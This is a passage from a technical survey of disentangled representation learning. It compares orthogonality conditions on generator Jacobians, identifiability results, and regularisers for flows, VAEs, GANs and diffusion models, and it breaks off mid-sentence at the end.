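Suppose the two latent dimensions are a radius $r$ and an angle, independent and uniform. The Jacobian columns are orthogonal everywhere, so C1 holds. The radius column has length 1, but the angle column has length $r$, so a turn of 10 degrees moves the point by 0.17 at radius 1 and by 0.35 at radius 2. The second singular value therefore depends on the first latent dimension, and C2 fails. Stretching the radius or the angle separately does not fix this, because the effect of a turn would still depend on the radius.

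Horizontal and vertical position satisfy both C1 and C2, but they are dependent. The possible positions form part of a ring, so some combinations of the two never occur. For example, the largest horizontal position occurs only when the vertical position is 0.

| Condition | Radius and angle | Horizontal and vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal columns (C1) | yes | yes |
| Each length depends only on its own dimension (C2) | no | yes |
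| Independent dimensions | yes | no |
| Every combination occurs | yes | no |

Radius and angle satisfy Simon and colleagues' conditions. The generator is analytic, and the boundary causes no trouble because the radius never reaches 0, where the angle would have no effect. The assumption about joint variation also permits a class that contains both codes. The two codes' column directions differ by a rotation through $\theta$, which changes when the angle varies alone. Only radius and angle can take every combination of values, so the theorem selects that code.

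Neither code is disentangled under Allen's definition. In a flat plane, only straight perpendicular axes, possibly rotated and stretched separately, satisfy C1 and C2. A piece of a ring is not a rectangle along any such axes, so these images have no disentangled representation in Allen's sense.

The theorem of Buchholz and colleagues for two factors supports radius and angle without any assumption about joint variation. If $\log r$ replaces $r$ as the first latent dimension, both columns have length $r$ and the generator is conformal. The logarithm of the radius and the angle are independent, with bounded ranges and densities, so no other factors with these properties could have a conformal generator.

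C2 therefore seems too strict a definition of what people mean by factors. Most people would describe a clock hand by its length and angle, and the same problem arises with more ordinary images. When a white square moves sideways, the pixels along its left and right edges change. A square 16 pixels wide has four times as many of these pixels as one 4 pixels wide, so its Jacobian column for position is twice as long. Position and size have orthogonal effects, but C2 fails because the effect of position depends on size. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, analyse a similar square and find that the generator is conformal but does not preserve distances. Position and scale are two of the factors in dSprites, and a definition of disentanglement should probably allow them.

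### The same factors on every run

Nelson and colleagues separate two properties that discussions of identifiability often combine. A model is statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained copy learns the same representation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the true factors. Both definitions allow a small error $\epsilon$ and simple differences such as a rotation or a change of order. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the encoders from two runs, $u$ gives the true factors of each image and $h$ is one of the allowed changes, the conditions are

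$$\|f_1-h\circ f_2\|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|h\circ f_1-u\|\le\epsilon$$

When a linear VAE is trained on Gaussian brightness and lamp factors, its successful runs agree with one another but are not correct. They all learn the same two mixtures of the factors, and neither mixture matches the lamp factor. Choosing the VAE runs that agree most with one another, as Duan and colleagues do, would not detect this error. Agreement is easier to test than correctness because it requires only two training runs, whereas testing correctness requires labelled factors.

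Nelson and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions about the data, that if the decoder nearly preserves distances and every run gives the same reconstructions, the latent spaces from different runs differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift and a small error. The error shrinks as the decoder gets closer to preserving distances exactly. Linear ICA can then determine the rotation if the latent vectors are suitably non-Gaussian.

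Recovering the true factors also requires that the true generator nearly preserve distances, that its factors be independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstruct the data perfectly. Preserving distances requires the columns to be nearly equal in length as well as nearly orthogonal, so this result covers far fewer generators than Simon and colleagues claim to cover.

The method worked fairly well even on images that probably do not meet these conditions exactly. Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on four image datasets and applied ICA to the latent vectors. They measured modularity, the extent to which each latent dimension encodes only one factor. ICA raised average modularity across the datasets from 0.39 to 0.65, while a β-VAE scored 0.59. On 3D Shapes, ICA raised it from 0.34 to 0.79. The β-VAE was better at storing each factor in a single dimension (0.55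 against 0.40). The researchers used labels to choose the strength of regularisation. Since ICA only applies a linear map to the latent space, the autoencoders must already have separated many of the factors along directions other than the latent axes.

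## Whether more orthogonal models separate factors better

Identifiability theorems rely on conditions that photographs may not meet, so experiments are needed to check whether models with more orthogonal columns separate human-named factors better. Rolínek and colleagues found that β-VAEs with a lower distance to orthogonality (DtO) tended to have higher disentanglement scores. However, a VAE's orthogonality is a by-product of its noise, which makes it hard to adjust separately. Researchers can vary it more directly by penalizing the Hadamard gap.

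### Entropy-ordered flows

Galperin and Köthe use this penalty in normalizing flows that they call entropy-ordered flows. For each image $x$, training minimises

$$-\log q(x)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_H(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is the density that the flow gives the image, $\mathcal{L}_H(x)$ is the Hadamard gap there, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0$ this is an ordinary flow.

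To save time, the method measures only one randomly chosen column $i$ per image and uses $D\log\|J_i\|$ in place of the sum of all $D$ log lengths. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose three columns have log lengths of 1, 0 and −1, and the log volume is −0.1. The sum of the log lengths exceeds the log volume by 0.1, but the three possible estimates of this gap are 3.1, 0.1 and −2.9. The noise matters most when the penalty is strong, because $\lambda$ multiplies the noise while the gap shrinks. At $\lambda=10$, the gap per dimension is about 0.002, but single estimates of it have a standard deviation of 0.030.

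After training, Galperin and Köthe compute the manifold entropy of each latent dimension and sort the dimensions from highest to lowest. They prove that a linear flow trained this way learns the PCA solution, for which sorting by entropy gives the usual order by variance. They add fresh Gaussian noise to the training images at every step, which stops the flow from memorising them. Dimensions whose entropy is close to that of the noise contain little besides noise.

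### Orthogonality and face attributes

Galperin and Köthe trained these flows on 28-by-28-pixel CelebA faces, each with 2,352 colour values, and measured two outcomes besides the gap.

One outcome Galperin and Köthe measured is how many features recur when training starts from a different random seed. For each pair of runs, they computed both Jacobians at 256 images, replaced each Jacobian with the nearest orthogonal matrix, and paired up the columns by their average squared cosine. They counted a feature as recurring if this value was at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The replacement is necessary because the strongest directions in the data otherwise dominate every column. When they randomly rotated the latent spaces of two trained flows, 527 features still counted as recurring without the replacement, but none did with it.

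The other outcome is TAD, an attribute score based on CelebA's 40 labels. For each attribute, TAD measures how well each latent dimension on its own separates faces with the attribute from faces without it, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. It counts only attributes that are nearly independent of the others and whose best dimension scores at least 0.75. TAD then adds up the gaps between the best and second-best dimensions' scores, so the total can exceed 1. For example, if the best dimension for glasses scores 0.90 and the next scores 0.60, glasses add 0.30.

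Two kinds of model in the table are new to this report. A nested-dropout flow also learns to reconstruct images from only its first few latent dimensions, and $\nu$ is the weight on that task. AnnealedVAE gradually increases how much information the latent vector can carry.

| Model | Gap, 300 leading features | Gap, 32 leading features | Recurring features | TAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 121 | 0.72 |
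| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary flow | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Nested-dropout flow, ν = 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Nested-dropout flow, ν = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.58 |
| FactorVAE | – | 0.38 | 16 | 0.72 |
| β-VAE | – | 0.50 | 10 | 0.46 |
| β-TCVAE | – | 0.55 | 10 | 0.44 |
| AnnealedVAE | – | 0.77 | 5 | 0.40 |
| PCA | 0 | 0 | 653 | 0.52 |

The gaps are per feature. The VAEs have only 32 latent dimensions, so the gap over 32 features is the fair comparison.

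Some orthogonality seems to help, since the ordinary flow scores zero on TAD and both penalised flows score much higher. But the flow with λ = 1 has a lower TAD than the one with λ = 0.1, even though it is about four times as orthogonal. Both flows' scores varied by only about 0.01 between seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. FactorVAE matches the λ = 1 flow on TAD, although its orthogonality gap is about ten times as large. PCA is exactly orthogonal but scores lower than either of them.

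Across the ten models, smaller 32-feature gaps tend to go with higher TAD scores, with a rank correlation of about −0.64, or −0.50 without the ordinary flow. The four VAEs follow this pattern, although β-VAE and β-TCVAE are too close to tell apart. The pattern reverses in nested-dropout flows, where raising $\nu$ from 0.1 to 10 cut the gap over all dimensions from 0.44 to 0.10 but also lowered TAD from 0.58 to 0.28.

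Among the entropy-ordered flows, TAD rose from 0.48 at λ = 0.01 to 1.00 at 0.1, then fell to 0.72 at 1, 0.60 at 3 and 0.45 at 10, while the gap shrank throughout. TAD probably fell because a strong penalty makes the flow nearly linear. Rotating the latent space can always make a linear generator's columns orthogonal, but this may not be possible for a curved generator. Galperin and Köthe measured how much each feature's direction in pixel space varies between images, from 0 for a fixed direction to 1 for unrelated ones. The average over the leading features fell from 0.32 at λ = 0.1 to 0.14 at 1 and 0.004 at 10. Turning a head changes different pixels depending on where the face's edges are, so a fixed direction cannot represent it well. At λ = 10, noise in the penalty may also have harmed training.

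TAD itself could account for part of the decline. If the λ = 1 flow used one latent dimension for the frame of a pair of glasses and another for the tint of the lenses, both would predict the glasses label, and the small margin between them would lower the flow's TAD score even though the split is sensible. The penalty changes orthogonality, linearity and perhaps the fineness of the features together, and the correlation can't show which of these affects the score.

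### The same flows on dSprites and 3D Shapes

Datasets with known factors avoid the problem of incomplete labels. Galperin and Köthe trained smaller, convolutional versions of their flows on dSprites and 3D Shapes and scored the ten highest-entropy dimensions.

| Model | dSprites MIG | dSprites DCI | 3D Shapes MIG | 3D Shapes DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
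| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| FactorVAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| PCA | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

These results compare penalty strengths, not measured gaps, and the better strength depends on the dataset. The weaker penalty did better on dSprites. On 3D Shapes, the stronger one had the highest DCI score of any model and about the same MIG as the weaker one. PCA, which is orthogonal on any dataset, had the lowest MIG on both.

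The flows did find roughly the right number of factors. On dSprites, the manifold entropies dropped sharply after the fifth dimension, and those five dimensions represented horizontal position, vertical position, scale and shape, with shape using two. None of the flows or VAEs isolated orientation. On 3D Shapes, the colours of the floor, wall and object each vary around a colour circle, and the flows used two dimensions for each circle. MIG penalises this, as it does when a VAE uses two dimensions for orientation.

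### Changing the images but not the factors

In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) changed the images to test whether orthogonality would still help, which a comparison between models can't show. They suspected that VAEs do well on dSprites and 3D Shapes because the factors happen to line up with the directions of variance that a VAE is biased toward.

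Zietlow and colleagues trained β-VAEs from many random seeds and kept those with the highest MIG (the disentangled models) and the lowest (the entangled models). They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, based on that image's true factor values. This network was trained to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled model's latent vectors and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled model's. The pattern left each image's factor values unchanged and could change a pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on 3D Shapes, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

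The table shows MIG, averaged over ten seeds. SlowVAE is a VAE that also learns from the order of images in a sequence. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) also uses sequences but is not a VAE.

| Model | 3D Shapes, original | 3D Shapes, altered | 3D Shapes, noise | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
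| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On 3D Shapes, the designed pattern reduced the β-VAE almost to the level of a plain autoencoder (0.06), while random noise did no harm. The β-VAE's DCI disentanglement also fell from 0.73 to 0.43, and its FactorVAE score from 0.80 to 0.54. PCL's scores barely moved, so the factors were still recoverable. Sequence information alone doesn't explain PCL's resistance, because SlowVAE had that information too. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because noise alone lowered several scores and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did.

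Stronger regularisation restored some of the lost MIG, but only when it left fewer active latent dimensions than factors. Zietlow and colleagues discarded those runs.

The three-pixel generator shows how such a small change could have a large effect. Adding 0.2 times the sum of brightness and tilt to the left pixel changes the columns to (1.2, 1, 1) and (1.2, 0, −1), which still meet at 81 degrees. But because the columns have similar lengths, this small departure from 90 degrees rotates the exactly orthogonal latent axes by 21 degrees. A VAE that learned those axes would mix about 0.94 of brightness with 0.35 of tilt in one dimension.

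Something similar probably happened in the experiment. The network that draws the pattern first compresses all the factor values into a single number, so every factor that affects this number changes the pattern in the same direction, and the factors' columns share a component. If this is right, the VAE still favoured orthogonal columns, but this led it to the wrong axes because the factors' effects were no longer orthogonal.

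The alteration deliberately targets a weakness of VAEs, so it does not show how often natural images have the same problem. But it shows that good scores on the standard datasets depend on a property of the images unrelated to which factors they contain.

### Sparse effects instead of orthogonal ones

When two factors change the image equally strongly, orthogonality doesn't distinguish their axes from rotated ones. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* (Rhodes and Lee, 2021) addresses this case by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the entries in a VAE's Jacobian, which favours latent dimensions that each change few pixels.

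Suppose two latent dimensions each change one of two pixels, so their columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the columns are about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The Hadamard gap is zero in both cases, but the sum of absolute values rises from 2 to 2.83, so the penalty is lower for the original axes.

Rhodes and Lee tested the method on images of three identical black dots at independent positions. By symmetry, moving any of the dots has an equally strong effect. In the β-VAE, latent dimensions moved several dots together. Adding the sparsity penalty separated the movements of individual dots into different dimensions. The penalised model was also better at separating the four arms in images made by tiling four photographs of a robot arm.

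The improvement was only local. Rhodes and Lee computed MIG within small regions, where every factor stays close to a randomly chosen value, and averaged it over 20 regions. When the regions had a radius of a tenth of each factor's range, their model scored higher than six VAE methods over ten seeds each. Over the full range, its score was indistinguishable from the β-VAE's. A latent dimension can follow one dot in part of the latent space and a different dot elsewhere. A global match is impossible on this dataset because the three dots are identical, so there is no way to tell from an image which one is the "first".

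Sparsity is a poor criterion for finding factors that affect the whole picture. In the three-pixel generator, the absolute values sum to 5 for brightness and tilt, but to only 4.24 for the 45-degree mixture, in which one direction mostly lights the left pixel and the other mostly lights the right. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the mixture, while requiring orthogonality correctly identifies brightness and tilt. Rhodes and Lee expect the penalty to help little with images of a single robot arm, because its movements all affect the same part of the picture.

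The two biases are still related, because effects on separate pixels are always orthogonal. Galperin and Köthe's flows became sparse without a sparsity penalty. At λ = 1, the most local of the flow's 300 leading features affected about 3% of the pixel values, while the most local feature in every VAE affected more than a quarter.

### Agreement between seeds

Agreement between models trained with different seeds is another way to judge a model without labels when neither orthogonality nor sparsity is reliable for a given dataset. Duan and colleagues' method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), runs the encoders of two such VAEs on the same images and measures how strongly each latent dimension of one is related to each dimension of the other. It excludes dimensions that have reverted to the prior.

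For each remaining dimension, UDR squares the strongest relation and divides it by the sum of all that dimension's relations, then averages over both models. If two models have two dimensions each, and every dimension has a relation of 0.9 with one dimension of the other model and 0.1 with the other, the score is $0.81/1.0=0.81$. If one model's axes are rotated 45 degrees relative to the other's, every relation is about 0.7 and the score is $0.49/1.4=0.35$. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons with models trained from other seeds.

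On dSprites and 3D Shapes, UDR's rankings correlated on average at 0.54 with those of four label-based scores, or 0.60 when comparing models across different settings. The label-based scores correlated with one another at 0.67, so UDR agreed with them only a little less closely than they agreed among themselves. UDR was also slightly better than the label-based scores at predicting how fairly classifiers trained on the representations treated different groups (0.80 against 0.72).

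Duan and colleagues name two weaknesses of this score. A single good model among many bad ones scores low because no other model has a similar representation. Models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than models that learn all of them, because they tend to separate those factors more cleanly.

On 3D Shapes, Zietlow and colleagues found a counterexample to UDR's assumption that entangled models differ from one another. Four entangled β-VAEs all mixed wall colour and orientation in much the same way. In a plane of two latent dimensions, the angle encoded colour and the distance from the centre encoded orientation. If each colour also lies at the same angle in every model, the models would have matching dimensions that each mix both factors.

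Seeds can agree for an even more trivial reason, which is that they all start with the same features. Galperin and Köthe's flows contain twelve matrices that mix all the dimensions. After 100 passes through the data, about 47 features recurred between seeds when training could adjust all twelve matrices, and about 3 when they stayed fixed. The flows with fixed matrices were still close to orthogonal, with a gap of 0.030 per dimension. When Galperin and Köthe removed the matrices, about 1,830 of the 2,352 features recurred, but most were single pixels because the flow had never rotated its latent space away from the pixel axes.

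Agreement between models also depends on whether one compares the values of a latent dimension or its effect on the image. Suppose one model describes a bar by its left and right edges, and another by its left edge and width. The two left-edge dimensions always have the same value, so UDR would count them as a match, but the squared cosine between their effects is only 0.5. Real models show the same discrepancy. About six FactorVAE dimensions had squared correlations of at least 0.95 between seeds, but the squared cosines for its six best-matched directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.89.

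The standard datasets could explain both the correlations between UDR and the label-based scores and those between DtO and disentanglement. If the factors in a dataset have nearly perpendicular effects of different strengths, a VAE that finds the orthogonal axes also finds the factors, and does so again when trained from another seed. Orthogonality, agreement between seeds and label-based scores then rise together. On altered images like those of Zietlow and colleagues, a VAE might stay just as orthogonal and consistent while its MIG falls. Measuring DtO and UDR on those images would test this. Neither score can replace labels for a collection of photographs until someone shows that its factors have perpendicular effects.

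## Training GANs to have orthogonal effects

A GAN's loss depends only on the images, and a GAN has no encoder noise that would favour one set of latent axes over a rotated one. In *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, Ramesh, Choi and LeCun found that the right singular vectors of a GAN trained on CelebA had little relation to the latent axes, whereas several of the right singular vectors of a β-VAE were close to the axes.

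Researchers make a GAN's latent axes orthogonal in their effects by adding a penalty to the generator's loss. Galperin and Köthe penalise the Hadamard gap in flows, but this gap is harder to compute in a GAN, so GAN penalties use quantities that can be computed with only a few extra passes through the generator.

### Turning the singular vectors towards the axes

Ramesh and colleagues first looked at ordinary GANs. They moved a latent vector a small step along one of the right singular vectors of the generator's Jacobian, recomputed the singular vectors at the new point, and repeated. Along these paths, CelebA faces tended to change in only one or two properties at a time. But the strongest direction turned the head from one starting point and changed hair length from another. The paths were also curved, so none of them followed a single latent dimension.

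Their regulariser straightens these paths by turning the singular vectors towards the latent axes. It estimates the leading one by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $J^{\top}J$ and rescales it to length 1, so that the direction with the strongest effect comes to dominate. For the resulting estimate $\hat v$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i\ge2}\hat v_i^2-\hat v_1^2=1-2\hat v_1^2$$

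The penalty is −1 when $\hat v$ lies along the first latent axis and 1 when $\hat v$ is perpendicular to that axis. For brightness and tilt, the penalty is −1. After the 45-degree mixing, $\hat v$ is (0.71, 0.71) and the penalty rises to 0.

Finding the second singular vector normally requires removing the part of the estimate that lies along the first. Ramesh and colleagues assume that the first vector is already aligned with its coordinate axis and set the second vector's entry on that axis to zero, which lets them estimate all the vectors in parallel. This assumption is false early in training, so they give the leading vectors more weight. Without the weights, the alignment failed. If every singular vector were perfectly aligned, DtO would be zero.

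On dSprites, the regularised GAN scored 92.3 on the linear-classifier metric from Higgins and colleagues, compared with 99.2 for β-VAE, 84.9 for PCA and 73.5 for InfoGAN. This score may understate the GAN's quality, because computing it required a separately trained encoder that did not always find the right latent vector. There is no score for the same GAN without the penalty, so the result does not show how much the penalty helped.

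For CelebA, the researchers named the factors by eye. They found the most factors when they tried to align 32 singular vectors, although the penalty in that model was too weak to produce clear alignment. In a model with 16 vectors and a stronger penalty, three dimensions changed hair darkness and three others changed the smile. The researchers attribute this overlap to the remaining misalignment, but the result with 32 vectors suggests that alignment was not the only thing that mattered.

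### The Hessian Penalty

*The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) instead proposed that the effect of one latent dimension should not depend on the values of the others. Each pixel has a Hessian $H$, a table of second derivatives whose entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the effect of $z_i$ changes as $z_j$ changes. The penalty sums the squared off-diagonal entries for each pixel and takes the largest sum.

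If this penalty is zero everywhere, each pixel's value is a sum of separate functions, one for each latent dimension. Ordinary images cannot satisfy this condition exactly. For example, a ball's position determines which pixels its colour affects, so position and colour have to interact. Peebles and colleagues applied the penalty to activations in the generator's earlier layers, where the condition may be easier to meet.

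They tested the penalty on ProGAN, a GAN that starts training on small images and adds layers for larger ones, with 12 latent dimensions. One dataset, CLEVR-Simple, contains rendered objects that vary in colour, shape and two position coordinates. Fine-tuning with the penalty left six dimensions that controlled these four factors and six with almost no effect. The largest entry of a pixel's Hessian was on the diagonal in 86% of cases, up from 70%, so the penalty had its intended effect on the derivatives. It worked less well on scenes with two objects, where one dimension changed the colour of both, even though the two colours varied independently in the data.

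### Penalising the inner products

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, penalise overlap between columns directly. Their method, OroJaR, adds up

$$\sum_{i\ne j}(J_i\cdot J_j)^2$$

over several layers of the generator, using the Jacobian of each layer's output. A linear generator shows the difference from the Hessian Penalty. All its second derivatives are zero, so the Hessian Penalty is zero too, however much the columns overlap. Applied directly to three small generators, the two penalties give:

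| Generator | Hessian Penalty | OroJaR |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and tilt | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness and lamp | 0 | 2 |
| Radius and angle | between 1 and 2 | 0 |

The effects of brightness and lamp have an inner product of 1, which OroJaR counts twice, once for each order of the pair. Radius and angle are the opposite case, because changing the angle has a larger effect when the radius is larger.

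The last row also contradicts Wei and colleagues' argument that OroJaR indirectly makes the Hessian diagonal. They write the squared second derivative as a combination of four inner products and reason that all four are small if the columns are orthogonal and change smoothly. But the formula divides these products by the sizes of two small steps, and for radius and angle the result is 1 however small the steps are.

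Computing every column at each training step would take too long, so OroJaR estimates the penalty from random directions. Let $v$ have one entry per latent dimension, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

$$\|Jv\|^2=\sum_i v_i^2\,\|J_i\|^2+2\sum_{i<j}v_iv_j\,(J_i\cdot J_j)$$

Every $v_i^2$ is 1, so the first sum is the same for all $v$ and adds nothing to the variance. In the second, each product $v_iv_j$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Products for different pairs are uncorrelated, because at least one sign occurs in only one of the two pairs and makes their joint average zero. The variances therefore add:

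$$\mathrm{Var}_v\,\|Jv\|^2=4\sum_{i<j}(J_i\cdot J_j)^2=2\sum_{i\ne j}(J_i\cdot J_j)^2$$

Peebles and colleagues had proved the same identity for the Hessian, with $v^{\top}Hv$ in place of $\|Jv\|^2$. The factor of 2 only changes the weight of the penalty.

For brightness and lamp, raising both changes the image by (2, 1, 1), which has squared length 6. Raising brightness and lowering the lamp changes it by (0, 1, 1), which has squared length 2. The variance of the squared length is 4, twice the OroJaR value in the table. For brightness and tilt, the squared length is always 5, so the variance is 0. Training has to rely on a few random vectors, and Peebles and colleagues typically used two. With two, the sample variance for brightness and lamp is 8 half the time and 0 the other half, so the estimate is correct on average but noisy.

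Wei and colleagues approximate $Jv$ by a finite difference:

$$Jv\approx\frac{G(z+\varepsilon v)-G(z)}{\varepsilon}$$

with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Two random vectors then need three passes through the generator, whether it has 12 latent dimensions or 512. The step changes all the latent dimensions at once, so with 12 of them it has length 0.35, and the estimate includes some of the generator's curvature. For radius and angle at radius 1, this error is small, and the variance comes out at about 0.01 instead of 0.

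### How well OroJaR worked

Wei and colleagues trained ProGANs on the CLEVR datasets and on Edges+Shoes, which mixes 50,000 outline drawings with 50,000 images of shoes. They also trained a smaller GAN on dSprites. They measured disentanglement with Zhu and colleagues' Variation Predictability (VP) score, which measures how accurately a network can tell which latent dimension changed between two images. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of generated and real images and is lower for better images. One comparison method, SeFa, leaves the trained GAN unchanged and chooses new latent directions from the weights of its first layer.

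| Method | Edges+Shoes VP | Edges+Shoes FID | CLEVR-Simple VP | CLEVR-Simple FID | CLEVR-Complex VP | CLEVR-Complex FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 15.5 | 10.8 | 27.2 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 5.5 |
| InfoGAN | 15.6 | 10.4 | 28.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 4.2 |
| SeFa | 24.1 | 10.8 | 58.4 | 3.8 | 30.9 | 5.5 |
| Hessian Penalty | 28.6 | 17.3 | 71.3 | 6.1 | 42.9 | 7.1 |
| OroJaR | 32.3 | 16.1 | 76.9 | 4.9 | 48.8 | 10.7 |

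OroJaR has the highest VP on all three datasets, but its images are worse than those of the ordinary GAN. Choosing better directions in the ordinary GAN, as SeFa does, gives much of the improvement in VP on CLEVR-Simple and dSprites. On dSprites, VP was 30.9 for the ordinary GAN, 48.6 for SeFa and 54.7 for OroJaR. Applying OroJaR to the first layer alone gave 47.6.

The advantage over the Hessian Penalty is less certain. The table gives results for one model per method and dataset, with no spread across random seeds. Wei and colleagues found that OroJaR worked better after they removed the normalisation and activation from the generator's first layer, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. VP also does not compare latent dimensions with known factors. If one dimension always turned and enlarged an object while another always moved and recoloured it, a network could easily tell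 them apart, and VP would be high even though each dimension mixed two factors.

The claims about particular factors rest on latent traversals judged by eye. On dSprites, OroJaR appeared to separate horizontal position, vertical position, rotation, size and shape, and left the sixth dimension unused. The Hessian Penalty appeared to mix rotation with position and size with shape. On CLEVR-Complex, which has two objects and ten factors, the displayed OroJaR dimensions controlled the colour of one object and the shape of each. dSprites has labels for all its factors, so the dSprites judgements could have been checked with a score such as MIG, using an encoder like the one Ramesh and colleagues trained.

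Wei and colleagues do not report the angles between the columns, so it is also unclear how orthogonal the effects became. The OroJaR penalty also depends on the columns' lengths, so halving every column reduces it to a sixteenth without changing the angles. Peebles and colleagues had noticed that a layer's weights could similarly shrink without any disentanglement, so they usually applied their penalty after normalisation layers. OroJaR instead acts directly on the outputs of the linear layers.

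It also covers only the first ten layers of ProGAN and the first four of the dSprites GAN, not the final image. Changes that are orthogonal in those layers can still overlap in the image, just as doubling the left pixel's values made brightness and tilt overlap.

### Equally long columns in StyleGAN2

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, introduced a penalty that favours orthogonal columns for a different purpose. They wanted a step of fixed size in latent space to change the image by a fixed amount, because generators with smoother mappings tended to produce better-formed objects. StyleGAN2 first converts its random input into an intermediate latent vector $w$, and the penalty uses the Jacobian with respect to $w$:

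$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\big(\|J^{\top}y\|-a\big)^2$$

Here $y$ is an image of random Gaussian pixel values, and $a$ is a running average of $\|J^{\top}y\|$. One backpropagation pass computes $J^{\top}y$ as the gradient of the inner product between the generated image and $y$.

This path length regularisation favours Jacobians whose columns are orthogonal and equally long, as the SVD of $J$ shows. Rotating $y$ does not change its distribution, and rotating $J^{\top}y$ does not change its length, so only the singular values matter. The penalty therefore measures how much $\|\Sigma\tilde y\|$ varies, where $\tilde y$ is a Gaussian vector with one entry for each of the $L$ latent dimensions. If $L$ is large, the length of $\tilde y$ is almost always close to $\sqrt L$, but its direction is random, so $\|\Sigma\tilde y\|$ is nearly constant only if $\Sigma$ stretches every direction equally, with all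 singular values at $a/\sqrt L$.

Even a perfect result wouldn't determine the latent axes, because orthogonal columns of equal length stay orthogonal under every rotation. The penalty is the same for any rotation $R$ of the axes, whether or not the columns are orthogonal, because $(JR)^{\top}y=R^{\top}J^{\top}y$ has the same length as $J^{\top}y$. If one axis controls brightness and another controls tilt, rotating them by 45 degrees so that each changes both leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty also reduces the differences in column length that PCA and VAEs use to find their axes.

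The pressure towards orthogonality may be weak in practice. *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) points out that, when $y$ has many dimensions, $\|J^{\top}y\|$ is close to the overall size of the Jacobian, $\|J\|_F$. Between random images $y$, $\|J^{\top}y\|$ varies by only about 3% if there are 512 equally strong directions, and by about 7% if the effective number of directions is 100. In the paper's StyleGAN2, $\|J\|_F$ averaged about 80 and typically deviated from this by about 17 (21%) between latent vectors. Unequal singular values would cause that much variation only if the effective number of directions were about 12. Otherwise, most of the penalty comes from differences in the Jacobian's overall size between latent vectors.

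Karras and colleagues found that the singular values moved closer together but that the Jacobian did not become orthogonal. On face photographs, the penalty lowered perceptual path length, a measure of how quickly images change along a latent path, from 158 to 123 and barely changed FID. On photographs of cars, path length fell from 982 to 651, but FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43. These results are evidence of a smoother generator, but none of the measures compares latent dimensions with factors.

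### Later GANs and diffusion models

Hahm, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, carried this idea over to diffusion models. Differentiating through the whole sequence of denoising steps would be too expensive, so they penalise the map from the noisy image to an intermediate layer of the denoising network, one step at a time. For flat latent coordinates and a single latent vector, their loss reduces to

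$$\frac{\sum_i s_i^4}{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values. It is smallest when they are all equal and does not change if the whole Jacobian is rescaled. Brightness and tilt give 0.52, close to the minimum of 0.5, and so does any rotation of them. Hahm and colleagues report smoother interpolation between images and more precise editing, but a user still needs another way to find the direction for a particular attribute.

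GAN designers have since found that they don't need path length regularisation if they only want good images. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, classed it as an aid to image manipulation and removed it along with StyleGAN2's other special features. Removing them all worsened FID from 7.5 to 12.5 in short training runs, but a better loss and a newer network architecture more than made up for this. Their final model reached an FID of 2.75 on 256-by-256-pixel faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

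A 2026 GAN uses orthogonality to separate two groups of latent dimensions. Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, train on images from several labelled domains, such as dogs, cats and wild animals. Content is what the domains share, such as pose, and style is specific to a domain, such as breed. The two can be statistically dependent, but their effects on the image must be orthogonal. With $J_c$ and $J_s$ as the Jacobian columns for content and style, the penalty is

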